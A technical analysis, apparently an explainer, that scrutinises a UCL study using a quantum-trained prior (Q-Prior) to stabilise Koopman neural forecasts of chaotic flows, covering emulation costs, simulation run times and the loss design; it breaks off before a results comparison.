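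The team also varied the circuit from 4 to 15 qubits and from 2 to 12 layers on IQM's processors, and found that the sampled distributions got worse as the circuit grew. When they trained the final set-up from five random starts, the MMD varied by less than 5%.

### Ten or fifteen qubits, 50 or 500 epochs

The preprint is inconsistent about several basic facts of the run. The published abstract and the instructions with the team's code on GitHub clear up some of them.

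The number of qubits is the easiest detail to resolve, and it appears to be ten for the hardware run. In the results section, Wang and colleagues say they used 15 qubits and 240 angles for the channel flow, without separating the hardware from the emulator. In the methods section, the hardware circuit has ten qubits. Their list of resources gives 15 qubits and about 300 angles for the emulator, and ten qubits and about 240 angles for Garnet. The list fits the arithmetic better, because 15 qubits with three rotations per qubit in each layer would have 225 angles after five layers and 270 after six, but never 240. Their example command for the channel flow on GitHub also uses ten qubits.

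The channel-flow forecasting program on GitHub loads a Q-Prior called "Q-Prior_iqm_0-9_32768". The "iqm" points to the hardware, and "0-9" could well mean ten qubits numbered from zero, but 32,768 is the number of strings that fifteen qubits can produce. The number may count something else, or the team may have expanded the ten-qubit result to fit a finer histogram.

Another slip is the supplement's statement that each batch of shots typically gave between 8,000 and 20,000 distinct outcomes. Ten qubits have only 1,024 possible outcomes. Even with fifteen qubits, 20,000 shots should yield at most about 15,000 distinct outcomes, so the figures probably refer to the number of shots.

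Wang and colleagues twice say that training took 50 epochs, both times in passages about the hardware. Elsewhere they write that it took 400 to 500 epochs "across all simulations and experiments". The GitHub example for the channel flow uses 500, but this may be an emulator setting, because the only listed options are the number of qubits and the number of epochs, with none for choosing a quantum computer. Most likely, training ran for 50 epochs on Garnet and several hundred on the emulator.

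A related and more important uncertainty is whether Wang and colleagues first trained the circuit on a simulator. The paper's training algorithm begins with random angles, but its description of the hardware optimisation mentions gradients from a simulator that were available "during pre-training". If they trained the circuit on a simulator and then transferred the angles to Garnet, the quantum computer refined a solution that a conventional computer had largely found. That would make the figure of fifty epochs easier to understand. The passage is too short to show whether this happened in the published run.

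### Velocity bins or positions on the grid

Wang and colleagues describe the strings in two ways, as grid points and as velocities, and are quite specific about both. For grid points, the supplement gives a recipe for drawing positions at random according to the fluid's speed. For velocities, it has a one-dimensional histogram with between 1,024 and 32,768 bins.

The first description doesn't fit the number of grid points. The slice has 36,864 points at full resolution and 4,096 after the reduction to 64 × 64, and neither ten nor fifteen qubits would give one state per point at either size. Ten qubits could label a 32 × 32 grid. A further reduction to that size is possible, since the GitHub program that trains the channel-flow circuit reads a file called "reduced_data".

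The evidence for velocity bins is stronger. The team trained a classical model on individual velocity values to test whether it could replace the circuit, and they say it targets the same quantity as the circuit. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the circuit reproduces the flow's velocity distribution.

The team's later theory also supports this reading. *Foundations of Practical Quantum Advantage in Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Chaos* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the Q-Prior to several points of the flow at once, using q qubits for each point and so kq qubits for k points. It describes the earlier work as the "single-site" version. Giving each point its own qubits makes sense if they encode the value at that point. If the strings were positions, one set of qubits would already cover the whole grid.

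Both descriptions may be accurate for different stages of the project. For the published run on Garnet, the velocity-bin description fits better, because Wang and colleagues call the cut from 1,024 to 256 bins a change to the histogram.

### One circuit or 595

In their storage calculations, Wang and colleagues count 595 trained circuits for the channel flow, one for each snapshot. They seem to have counted the Garnet circuits the same way. They list the full set of hardware Q-Priors at 2.0 megabytes, which is enough for hundreds of circuits, since 240 angles take up only about two kilobytes.

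Garnet can hardly have trained all 595 circuits. If the 11 hours covered all of them, each would have had 67 seconds. To fit even one run of 20,000 shots into each of 50 rounds, Garnet would have had to take a shot every 67 microseconds, with no time left for finding gradients or exchanging data. If the 11 hours were for one circuit, the full set would have taken about nine months of continuous running.

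Using a separate circuit for each snapshot would also be an odd way to learn an invariant measure. Each circuit would learn the velocities at a single moment, and only combining them would give the long-run distribution.

The other sources suggest a single Q-Prior. Wang and colleagues refer to "a one-time, offline-trained quantum generative model" in the abstract of the published article, and the forecasting program on GitHub loads one file. They therefore most likely used Garnet to train one circuit on the pooled data, or perhaps a handful of circuits. In that case the 2.0 megabytes are a projection, and the angles from the hardware run would fit into a few kilobytes.

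## The emulator runs: the same calculation on ordinary computers

The UCL team used only an emulator to train the circuits for two of its three test systems. For the channel flow, it trained one circuit on an emulator and another on Garnet. An emulator stores all the circuit's amplitudes and updates them gate by gate. With ten or fifteen qubits, there are so few amplitudes that an ordinary computer can do the quantum computer's part of the work within minutes.

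| System | Machine | Qubits | Layers | Adjustable angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Emulator | 10 | 4 | About 120 |
| Kolmogorov flow | Emulator | 10 | 6 | About 180 |
| Channel flow | Emulator | 15 | 6 | About 300 |
| Channel flow | Garnet | 10 | 8 (inferred from the angles) | About 240 |

The figures for the two smaller systems, like Garnet's, correspond to three rotations per qubit in each layer, but the 300 for the emulated channel flow is approximate. Wang and colleagues drew 20,000 samples at a time from the emulator, as they did from Garnet, although an emulator calculates every probability exactly.

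The team quotes two improvements in the study's abstract, up to 17.25% and up to 29.36%. It obtained both for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, without using quantum hardware.

### Why the team used the hardware for one case

Wang and colleagues say that today's quantum computers need extreme cooling and frequent maintenance and recalibration, which makes it difficult to train continuously on many datasets. They therefore tested the idea without noise first and saved the hardware for the channel flow, which they call the most stringent test because the leading classical methods failed on it.

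The practical reasons are convincing, but I'd qualify the claim about stringency.

Without a Q-Prior, the channel-flow model collapsed to an almost static field, so even a rough prior could improve it a lot. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model already worked fairly well without a Q-Prior, so it had less to gain, and a noisy prior could easily have cancelled that gain. This makes the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system the more sensitive test of whether Garnet's output was good enough.

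### The two channel-flow versions

The emulated and hardware versions rank differently on two measures, one of which is the distribution of velocities in the finished forecasts. Wang and colleagues found that with the emulated Q-Prior, this distribution matched the simulation's almost perfectly in position and shape. With the Garnet Q-Prior, the peak was lower and slightly displaced, but the match was still much better than without any Q-Prior.

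Wang and colleagues also map the error at each point of the flow. Without a Q-Prior, the largest errors exceeded 10%. With the emulated Q-Prior, errors were below 4% in most regions, and with the Garnet Q-Prior they were lower still and more evenly spread. The researchers take this as a sign of better generalisation and stability. They don't give an average error for the Garnet map or say how many forecasts the maps cover.

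It would be surprising if a noisier machine produced a better prior, but several ordinary effects could explain the result.

One possible explanation is that a forecast can have low pointwise error and still get the distribution wrong, as the constant guess for the logistic map showed. Once a forecast has lost track of the true flow, making its fluctuations 10% too weak lowers its mean squared error by almost 10%. However, weaker fluctuations should narrow the velocity distribution and raise its peak, and the peak in the Garnet version was too low, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

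Noise could also have helped by smoothing the Q-Prior. Part of the penalty in the forecasting model's training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q · ln(q/p) over all velocity bins, where q is the share of the model's values in a bin and p is the Q-Prior's probability for it. The penalty is severe if the model predicts speeds that have almost no probability in the Q-Prior. For example, a bin with q = 1% and p = 0.001% adds 0.069. If noise spread a fifth of the Q-Prior's samples evenly over 256 bins, p would rise to about 0.08% and the bin would add only 0.025. A smoother Q-Prior therefore reduces the penalty for predicting rare speeds. The same noise would also lower the peak, as observed.

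Fry, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) had already used noise to help simulated quantum circuits forecast chaotic series, in *Optimizing quantum noise-induced reservoir computing for nonlinear and chaotic time series prediction*. But they could adjust the noise to improve the forecasts, while the UCL team had to accept whatever noise Garnet produced.

The difference in circuit size may matter more than the noise. The Garnet histogram had only 256 bins, while the emulated circuit spread the same number of samples over 32,768 possible outcomes. If the team used the emulated samples at full resolution, the noise-free emulator produced the more uneven histogram. The versions also differed in the number of angles and probably the number of training rounds.

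Finally, the difference could be due to chance. The team reports less than 5% variation over five random starts, but this is variation in the quantum circuit's MMD, not in the forecast error. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues trained one version of a channel-flow model three times and got 92.7%, 93.6% and 94.6% agreement with unseen data. They rightly treated a 0.2-point difference from another version as insignificant.

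To show that Garnet's Q-Prior was better, the team would have to train the same circuit repeatedly on both machines, with equal numbers of qubits, layers, bins and shots, and train a new forecasting model each time. If the true difference were as large as the typical spread between runs, about 17 runs per machine would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The team could test the smoothing explanation by adding to the comparison a histogram of the data blurred by an ordinary program. If the blurred histogram worked equally well, the benefit would come from the blurring and wouldn't require a quantum computer.

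The follow-up includes a cleaner comparison, in which Wang and colleagues ran the same ten-qubit circuit in a noise-free simulation and on Garnet. They had trained the circuit on weather data to reproduce a correlation of about 0.963 between two places. The simulation returned 0.963 and Garnet returned 0.66 ± 0.088, so noise clearly reduced the correlation. Noise may affect a histogram of single-point velocities less, because the histogram doesn't depend on correlations between places.

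### What exact emulation costs

The state of ten qubits is described by 1,024 amplitudes. Each is a complex number taking 16 bytes in standard double precision, so together they need 16 kilobytes. The channel-flow circuit on Garnet had about 240 rotations and, if its qubits formed a chain, 72 CZ gates.

A rotation combines the amplitudes in 512 pairs, with about 28 additions and multiplications per pair, so the 240 rotations take about 3.4 million operations. The CZ gates add very little, because each one only reverses the sign of a quarter of the amplitudes. At a billion operations per second, a modest speed for one processor core, the emulator runs the circuit in about 3.4 milliseconds. It then has all 1,024 probabilities and can draw any number of samples without running the circuit again.

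Training for 50 rounds, with two extra runs per angle in each round, requires about 24,000 runs, which would take less than a minute and a half. An emulator can also find all the slopes in a round by working backwards through the circuit, which takes only as long as a few runs and cuts the total to about a second. These are estimates from counting operations, but even the slower method would take a week only if its estimate were too low by a factor of several thousand.

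A classical computer would therefore not take weeks to do the calculation that Garnet performed, even if the emulator had to include Garnet's noise. The standard exact method replaces the list of 1,024 amplitudes with a table of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, which needs only 16 megabytes of memory.

The team's other circuits also take little time to emulate. Training the fifteen-qubit version for 500 rounds with the backwards method would take about five minutes on the same single core. In their storage calculations, Wang and colleagues count a separate circuit for each of the 1,200 Kuramoto–Sivashinsky trajectories. Training all 1,200 circuits for 500 rounds would take a little over an hour.

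Every additional qubit doubles the list, so ten more multiply it by 1,024:

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory | What can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kB | Any computer |
| 20 | About a million | 16 MB | Any computer |
| 30 | About a billion | 16 GB | One large graphics processor |
| 40 | About a trillion | 16 TB | Hundreds of graphics processors |
| 50 | About a quadrillion | 16 PB | One of the largest supercomputers, with compression |

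At 30 qubits, an eight-layer circuit would take about three hours per run on the single core, but probably only seconds on a graphics processor of the type the team used. With more qubits, one chip soon runs out of memory. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) gives a limit of 34 qubits for one chip in JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, and its figures imply only 8 bytes per amplitude. Larger lists of amplitudes have to be split between chips, which must then exchange half their amplitudes for some gates.

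*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes how JUPITER reached 50 qubits. The simulator can use 16,384 chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each, or 2 petabytes. That is an eighth of what the standard format requires, so only two bytes are available per amplitude. Exact emulation of an arbitrary circuit therefore needs a supercomputer at around 40 qubits and approaches the limit of present machines at around 50.

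### Why the number of qubits doesn't settle the difficulty

*Quantum Computing through Computational Imaging* (2026) points out that these requirements come from storing every amplitude and don't apply to every classical method. Some highly entangled circuits are easy to simulate at any size. The UCL team's circuit would be one of them if all its rotation angles were multiples of 90°, but training doesn't restrict them to those values.

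A chain of qubits with only a few layers is also easy to simulate, whatever its angles. To see why, one can cut the chain into a left part and a right part and write its state as a sum of terms, each pairing one state of the left part with one state of the right. The Schmidt rank of the cut is the smallest number of terms needed. Two independent qubits have rank 1, while a pair that gives only 00 or 11 has rank 2 because it needs one term for each result.

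Rotations don't change the rank, and neither do CZ gates that lie entirely on one side of the cut. A CZ gate across the cut does one of two things to the right-hand qubit:

CZ = |0⟩⟨0| ⊗ I + |1⟩⟨1| ⊗ Z

If the left-hand qubit is 0, the right-hand one stays as it is (I). If the left-hand qubit is 1, the right-hand one's amplitude for 1 changes sign (Z). Each term in the sum can therefore become two terms, but no more. In a chain, only one CZ gate per layer crosses any given cut, so after L layers

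rank ≤ 2ᴸ

This limit doesn't depend on the length of the chain.

A matrix product state, the simplest kind of tensor network, uses the low rank to replace the long list of amplitudes with a row of small tables, one per qubit. Each table holds at most 2 × rank² numbers. For 50 qubits and eight layers, the rank is at most 256 and the tables together need about 70 megabytes, instead of 16 petabytes. A program can also draw samples directly from the tables, one qubit at a time. Jozsa, in *On the simulation of quantum circuits*, proves more generally that the simulation time grows in proportion to the number of qubits, but exponentially with the number of two-qubit gates that touch or cross any one qubit's line.

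### The 30 to 50 qubits that the team envisages

IQM quotes Wang as saying that weather forecasting may need only 30 to 50 high-fidelity qubits. The number of layers matters just as much, and the team's published estimates of it are very different. In the main text, Wang and colleagues propose about 50 qubits with fewer than 20 layers for the near term. In the supplement, they estimate 30 to 50 qubits and 50 to 100 layers for a weather grid of 1024 × 1024 points.

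For a 50-qubit chain, the limit on the rank gives these worst cases:

| Layers | Highest possible rank | Memory for the tables |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 70 MB |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 GB |
| 12 | 4,096 | 14 GB |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2.4 TB |
| 20 | About a million | 360 TB |

According to *Decomposition of Matrix Product States into Shallow Quantum Circuits* (2022), most programs handle ranks of up to about 1,000, and high-performance ones reach 10,000 to 100,000. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate any chain of about ten layers, and a supercomputer any chain of perhaps 16. Circuits with "fewer than 20 layers" include many that are easy to simulate and a few that might not be.

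Even those few could be manageable, because a trained circuit doesn't have to reach the highest possible rank. A program may be able to drop many of the smallest terms with little loss of accuracy. The team could check this by emulating circuits of 20 or 30 qubits exactly and counting the terms that are too large to drop.

With 50 to 100 layers, the limit on the rank no longer helps. A 30-qubit circuit would still be easy to emulate, because the full list of amplitudes needs 16 gigabytes at any depth. A 50-qubit circuit could be very difficult to emulate, but it would also be difficult to run on a quantum computer. With 50 layers, it would contain 2,450 CZ gates, and at an accuracy of 99.9% per gate only about 9% of runs would avoid a CZ error. At Garnet's 99.29%, about one run in 40 million would. Wang and colleagues say that such circuits need an accuracy above 99.9%.

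Noise can also make classical simulation easier. *Parallel classical simulation of noisy shallow circuits* (2026) proves that noisy chains with a fixed number of layers have no quantum advantage, even in the number of steps a highly parallel computer would need. It also cites an earlier result that classical computers can efficiently simulate noisy chains whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of qubits. These theorems describe how the amount of computation grows as circuits get larger, so they don't give a running time for a particular circuit of 50 qubits and 20 layers.

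The argument is weaker if the qubits don't form a chain. Garnet's are arranged in a grid, and a cut through a 7 × 7 grid, for example, can cross seven CZ gates per layer instead of one. The limit on the rank then becomes useless after about four layers. *Efficient classical simulation of random shallow 2D quantum circuits* (2020) presents a method that sweeps a matrix product state across the grid, dropping small terms, but stops if the rank gets too large. Kawabe, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Product Evolution*, build the tensor network along the circuit's depth instead of along the row of qubits, and find cases where this complements the standard method.

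The weather circuits the team has built are far smaller than the ones it envisages. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues use a ten-qubit circuit of depth five for the weather data and calculate the forecasts with a simulator. Their largest hardware test used 32 qubits to hold two copies of a 16-qubit state. An emulator needs only one copy, which takes up a megabyte of memory.

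## Timing evidence: which calculation takes weeks

In reports about the UCL study, "weeks" refers to how long a conventional simulation of a physical system can take. The word comes from Coveney's statement in the university's press release, which SciTechDaily's *AI Meets Quantum Computing and the Predictions Get Scary Accurate* (2026) reproduces. Coveney said that researchers can predict a complex system by running "a full simulation, which might take weeks", or by using an AI model that is quicker but less reliable over long periods.

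Both of these options run on conventional computers. In the next sentence, Coveney introduces the quantum circuit as a way to make the quick option more accurate. Garnet's calculation took under 11 hours, and an emulator can do the same work in a minute or two.

Coveney didn't say which simulation takes weeks. Among the study's test systems, only the channel flow is a plausible candidate, because the other two are much smaller. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky simulation has 512 points, and the channel-flow grid has 576 times as many points as even the original 256 × 256 grid of the Kolmogorov flow. Coveney may not have meant any of the three, since he went on to mention climate forecasting, blood flow and wind farms.

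### Why full simulation is slow

Large eddies in a turbulent flow break up into smaller ones, until viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. A full simulation has to resolve all of them, so the size of the smallest eddies determines the grid spacing.

How small they are depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the typical speed of the flow, L the size of its largest eddies and ν the viscosity. The smallest eddies have a size of about

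η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

where ε is the rate at which energy reaches them. The large eddies supply energy at a rate of roughly U³/L. Putting this in for ε gives

L/η ≈ Re^(3/4)

The grid therefore needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in three dimensions.

The grid spacing also limits the time step. In most flow solvers, the fluid can't cross more than about one cell per step without making the calculation unstable. Halving the spacing halves the longest possible step, so the number of steps needed to cover a given period also grows as Re^(3/4). The total cost is the number of points times the number of steps:

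Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

Suppose a simulation takes one day and the Reynolds number then goes up by a factor of ten. The new grid needs 5.6 times as many points in each direction, or 178 times as many in total, and the simulation needs 5.6 times as many steps. The amount of computation rises by a factor of 1,000, so the same computer would take 2.7 years.

The cube law assumes that the smallest eddies are the same size everywhere. Near a wall they are smaller, so a simulation can save points by using a coarser grid further out. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, worked out the cost for flow along a flat plate with such a grid. They also considered large-eddy simulation, which calculates the large eddies and uses a formula for the effect of the small ones:

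| Type of simulation | Grid points | Time steps | Cost | Cost of a tenfold rise in Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Re^2.05 | Re^0.86 | Re^2.91 | × 810 |
| Large-eddy, resolving the flow near the wall | Re^1.86 | Re^0.86 | Re^2.72 | × 520 |
| Large-eddy, with a formula for the flow near the wall | Re^1.00 | Re^0.14 | Re^1.14 | × 14 |

Coveney thus presents a choice between a full simulation and an AI model, which leaves out a conventional alternative. An engineer who can accept a formula for the flow near the wall avoids most of the steep rise in computation without machine learning.

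### The simulation behind the channel-flow data

The UCL team generated its channel-flow data with the lattice Boltzmann method, which doesn't solve for velocity and pressure directly. Each cell of the grid holds 19 numbers. One represents fluid particles at rest, and the other 18 represent particles moving towards neighbouring cells. In every time step, the numbers in each cell shift towards a local equilibrium, as if the particles had collided, and then travel to the next cell in their direction. Leaving out the force that drives the flow, the rule is

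fᵢ(x + cᵢ, t + 1) = fᵢ(x, t) − (1/τ) · [fᵢ(x, t) − fᵢ*(x, t)]

Here fᵢ is the number for direction i, fᵢ* is its equilibrium value, and cᵢ is the move to the neighbouring cell. The constant τ sets the viscosity. Adding up a cell's 19 numbers gives the fluid's density, and multiplying each number by its cᵢ before adding gives the momentum. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours, so a graphics processor can update thousands of cells at once.

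Wang and colleagues used a grid of 1024 × 192 × 192 cells (37.7 million). They started with the fluid at rest and put a block in the channel to stir up turbulence while a constant force drove the flow. After the fluid had passed through the channel 50 times, they removed the block and let the flow develop for another 50 passes. They then saved a cross-section halfway along the channel for 100 turnover times. They did three such runs.

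The friction Reynolds number was 180, which is low for turbulence. It is the distance from the wall to the middle of the channel in wall units, the natural length scale of the flow next to the wall. With 96 cells over that distance, each cell is about 1.9 wall units wide.

This was technically a large-eddy simulation because it included a formula for eddies smaller than a grid cell, but the formula must have had little effect. Yang and Griffin cautiously estimate that the smallest eddies near a wall are about one wall unit in size, and they allow a full simulation's grid spacing to be five times that size when estimating computing requirements. By that standard, the UCL grid was fine enough for a full simulation. The simulation's average velocities and fluctuations also agreed well with those from published full simulations.

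### An estimate of the run time

Wang and colleagues give no run time for these simulations, but readers can estimate one from the number of time steps and the published speeds of similar programs.

The number of steps depends on how far the fluid moves in each. The UCL team followed the set-up of Xue, Yao and Davidson (2022), in *Synthetic turbulence generator for lattice Boltzmann method*, whose first author, Xiao Xue, later became joint first author of the UCL study. The lattice Boltzmann method needs the fluid to move much more slowly than sound, which travels 0.58 cells per step. In the 2022 set-up the average speed was 15.37 metres per second, a step lasted 0.0000185 seconds and a cell was 1/90 of a metre wide. The fluid therefore moved

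15.37 × 0.0000185 × 90 ≈ 0.0256 cells per step

At this speed, one pass through 1,024 cells takes about 40,000 steps, and the 100 passes before sampling take 4.0 million.

The length of the sampling period is less certain, because "turnover time" has two common meanings in a channel. If it is the half-height divided by the average speed, 100 turnover times add 0.4 million steps. If it is the half-height divided by the friction velocity, a much lower speed calculated from the drag at the wall, they add 5.8 million. One run then has 4.4 or 9.8 million steps. With 37.7 million cells, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁴ or 3.7 × 10¹⁴ cell updates.

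Lauricella, Montessori and colleagues (2026), in *LBFAST*, measured 1.4 billion cell updates per second on one Nvidia A100, the type of graphics processor in the BEAST cluster. That was in double precision (about 16 significant digits), which Wang and colleagues say they used to generate their data. In single precision the program reached 2.3 billion. *High-order thread-safe lattice Boltzmann model for HPC turbulent flow simulations* (2024) reports about 2 billion in single precision on an RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming. For an older comparison, Habich, Feichtinger and colleagues (2011), in *Performance engineering for the Lattice Boltzmann method on GPGPUs*, reached 290 million in double precision on a Tesla C2070. These speeds give the following estimates:

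| Processor and precision | One run, shorter sampling | One run, longer sampling | Three longer runs in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, double | 33 hours | 73 hours | 9 days |
| A100, single | 20 hours | 45 hours | 6 days |
| RTX 3090, single | 23 hours | 51 hours | 6 days |
| Tesla C2070, double (ignoring memory limits) | 7 days | 15 days | 44 days |

Each run would take one and a half to three days in double precision on one modern graphics processor, and all three would take four to nine days one after another. With three processors, the runs could be done in parallel. The same job would have taken weeks on hardware from 2011.

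The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The UCL program may well be slower than a solver that specialists have tuned for speed, and a program three times slower would need up to four weeks for the three runs. It could also be faster. The main limit on such programs is how quickly the processor can move data to and from its memory, according to *Multi-GPU Acceleration of PALABOS Fluid Solver using C++ Standard Parallelism* (2025). An A100 with 1,555 gigabytes per second of bandwidth could manage at most 5.1 billion updates per second if it read and wrote all 19 numbers in double precision. At that rate, the longer run would take 20 hours.

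The time step is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues give it as 0.02 seconds, but the fluid would cross about 30 cells in that time, far more than the method allows. They mention 800 time steps in the same sentence, so 0.02 seconds is more likely the interval between saved snapshots, with 800 steps in each interval. If so, the fluid moved 0.037 cells per step, and all the run times above would fall by about 30%.

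Adding processors speeds up a simulation, but only up to a point. When Lauricella and colleagues split a fixed grid of 512 × 512 × 512 cells among 512 processors, the double-precision version ran only 40 times faster than on one. Each processor had so few cells that exchanging data with the others took up much of the time. The time steps also have to be computed in order, however many processors are available.

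### Faster flows and blood flow

At higher Reynolds numbers, "weeks" is realistic even on a large modern machine. Simulating the same channel at a friction Reynolds number of 1,000, with cells still 1.9 wall units wide, takes 5.6 times as many cells in each direction and 5.6 times as many steps. The amount of computation therefore increases by a factor of 5.6⁴, or roughly 950. Lauricella and colleagues reached about 80 billion double-precision updates per second with 64 A100s on grids of comparable size. At that speed, one run would take between three and seven weeks.

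Researchers have also simulated channels at a friction Reynolds number of 5,200, and Yang and Griffin use data from one of these simulations. With the UCL team's uniform grid, such a simulation would take almost 700,000 times as much computation as the original. The grid would have 910 billion cells, too many to fit into the memory of 512 A100s even with the compact storage that Lauricella and colleagues use. Simulations at such Reynolds numbers depend on grids that are fine only where the eddies are small, and they still need a very large computer.

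In the article published by IQM, Xue says the most accurate simulation of blood flow can take up to 24 hours on the fastest supercomputer available, which is too slow to help a doctor treat a stroke. This doesn't conflict with Coveney's "weeks", because run time depends on the computer as well as the problem. If the supercomputer had 10,000 graphics processors, a 24-hour run would amount to 27 years of work for one of them.

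The stroke example is a better argument for surrogates than the channel flow, because the doctor needs an answer within minutes. But the UCL study didn't simulate or forecast blood flow, so the example describes what the team hopes to do.

The case for a surrogate is weaker when there is no such deadline. *Thread-safe multiphase lattice Boltzmann model for droplet and bubble dynamics* (2025) argues that the speed of modern supercomputers makes machine learning "non-essential for studying complex flows". That is reasonable for a researcher who needs a few detailed simulations and can wait for them, but less convincing for someone who needs thousands of forecasts, or one forecast immediately.

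### Where the surrogate saves time

Forecasting is faster because a trained surrogate replaces the simulation. If the channel-flow snapshots are 800 time steps apart, the simulation takes about 22 seconds per snapshot on one A100, or about six hours for a forecast of 1,000 snapshots. The surrogate covers the same period by running a network with about 4.5 million parameters 1,000 times, which probably takes a few seconds, although Wang and colleagues don't report a measured time.

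The simulation computes far more than the surrogate. It gives all three velocity components in 37.7 million cells, or 113 million numbers per snapshot, while the surrogate predicts one value at each of 4,096 points in a single slice. Much of the surrogate's speed comes from leaving out the rest of the flow.

The surrogate runs equally fast with and without the Q-Prior, which appears only in the training loss. Without the Q-Prior, however, the channel-flow surrogate collapsed to an almost static field, so its forecasts were wrong. The quantum step could therefore make the surrogate's speed useful, but a classical method that kept the surrogate stable would save just as much time.

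Neither version removes the need for a full simulation. The order of work for the channel flow was:

1. Run the three flow simulations on conventional computers (an estimated four to nine days on one A100).
2. Train the quantum circuit on statistics from the simulations (under 11 hours of quantum runtime).
3. Train the surrogate for 500 epochs on one A100 (no time given).
4. Make the forecasts (probably seconds each).

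The first forecast takes longer than the simulations alone because it also requires all the training. The method saves time overall only after the surrogate has replaced enough later simulations. If step 1 takes nine days and step 3 takes ten hours (an invented figure), preparation takes about 240 hours, including the quantum step. Each forecast saves six hours, so the method breaks even after about 40 forecasts. Without the quantum step, which adds slightly to the total time, it would break even after about 38.

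This calculation also assumes that every forecast is for the same channel and Reynolds number. A different flow would probably need new simulations and new training. Wang and colleagues suggest that one Q-Prior might work for several similar systems, but they leave this for future research.

Wang and colleagues propose using the surrogate's channel-flow output as the incoming flow at the entrance of a larger simulation. Xue and colleagues had already generated this kind of incoming flow in 2022 with a formula that takes little compute and adds random waves to an average velocity profile. The resulting flow became realistic within about one channel height of the entrance, and after the fluid had passed through the channel 1.5 to 3 times. To show that the surrogate saves time in this application, Wang and colleagues would have to compare it with such a formula as well as with a full simulation.

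Wang and colleagues report gains in accuracy and data storage, but they don't compare the total time of their method with that of a simulation or a purely classical surrogate. SciTechDaily describes the method as "far more efficient", but the figure it cites to support this is for memory.

### The "days to weeks" in the table of quantum methods

The phrase "days to weeks" also appears in the preprint's supplement, where it has nothing to do with fluid simulation. Wang and colleagues compare the quantum resources of their method with those that other studies have reported for different quantum algorithms:

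| Method | Task | Reported quantum runtime |
|---|---|---|
| QIML | Learning a distribution for turbulence | Under 11 hours, once |
| Variational quantum eigensolver | Finding the lowest energy of a molecule | Days to weeks |
| Quantum embedding | Treating part of a molecular system quantum-mechanically | Days to weeks |
| Random circuit sampling | A benchmark for quantum computers | Seconds |

The variational quantum eigensolver, for example, adjusts a circuit until its output corresponds to a molecule's lowest energy. It can need up to ten million shots for each setting it tests, compared with 20,000 for QIML.

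The UCL method's 11 hours can't be set against "weeks" to show that it is some 30 times faster, because that ratio would compare learning a histogram of velocities with calculating the energy of a molecule. Wang and colleagues caution in the table's caption that it shows the scale of the resources and doesn't imply superiority across such different tasks.

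## Forecast comparisons: what the quantum-trained statistics added

The Q-Prior improved the forecasts in all three of the UCL team's tests, but the tests don't show that the prior had to come from a quantum circuit. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with the plain histogram of the flow data, which the circuit had learned to imitate, and that comparison would be needed to show it. When the group later tried a classical control in a weather study, they attributed the gain to the statistics themselves.

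### How the Q-Prior enters the forecasting model

The forecasting model is trained to find quantities that change by a linear rule even though the system itself does not. For example, squaring a number x at every step is a nonlinear rule, but the logarithm of x doubles each time. The Koopman operator, after which the model is named, is the linear rule that moves such quantities forward in time. Nobody knows the right quantities for a turbulent flow, so a neural network finds approximate ones.

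One prediction takes three steps:

z(t) = φ(u(t))

z(t+1) = K z(t)

û(t+1) = ψ(z(t+1))

The encoder φ turns the field u into a list of numbers z. For the two-dimensional flows, it compresses 4,096 values into 512. The matrix K moves z one step forward in time, and the decoder ψ turns the result back into a field, û. In a rollout, the decoded field becomes the encoder's next input.

Training adjusts all three parts to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

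L = L_recon + L_unitary + λ_KL · L_KL + λ_MMD · L_MMD

- The reconstruction term, L_recon = ‖û(t+1) − u(t+1)‖², penalises wrong values at individual points of the next field.
- The unitarity term, L_unitary = ‖KᵀK − I‖², penalises K for lengthening or shortening the encoded list. A matrix that lengthened it by 1% per step would enlarge it about 21,000 times over 1,000 steps.
- The KL term, L_KL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histogram of predicted values and the Q-Prior. It mainly penalises values that are rare in the Q-Prior.
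- The MMD term, L_MMD, measures the distance between the same two distributions in the way that the circuit's own training did.

The λ factors set the weight of the two statistical terms, and Wang and colleagues chose them by experiment. The version without a Q-Prior has only the first two terms.

With the KL term alone, the model often settled on fields that varied too little, a mistake that KL divergence penalises only lightly. Suppose the Q-Prior gives four speed bins shares of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A forecast that puts half its values in each of the middle two bins, and none in the slowest or fastest, has a divergence of only ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22. By comparison, 10% of the values in a bin where the Q-Prior has 0.01% would add 0.69. The team therefore added the MMD term. For the channel flow, it also added a peak term, which penalises differences between the fullest bins of the two histograms.

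The squared error in the reconstruction term can itself weaken the predicted fluctuations. Suppose a model can predict 98% of the variance of the next field, and the other 2% depends on information missing from its input. The prediction with the lowest squared error omits the unpredictable part, so its fluctuations are 1% too weak (√0.98 ≈ 0.99). A rollout that lost 1% at every step would keep 37% of its fluctuations after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. This could well happen in the channel flow, where fluid keeps entering the slice from outside. A penalty on the distribution counteracts this weakening because it is smallest when the predicted values vary as much as the real ones.

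During training, the model predicts one step ahead from a true field, and the program computes the penalty by comparing the values in that prediction with the Q-Prior. The penalty therefore doesn't act on rollouts directly, and any benefit to long forecasts comes from making each step slightly more realistic.

### Gains in the two emulated tests

For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the Kolmogorov flow, Wang and colleagues trained the Koopman model for 500 epochs with the Q-Prior and for 500 without it. They then compared the forecasts on data that they had kept out of the training:

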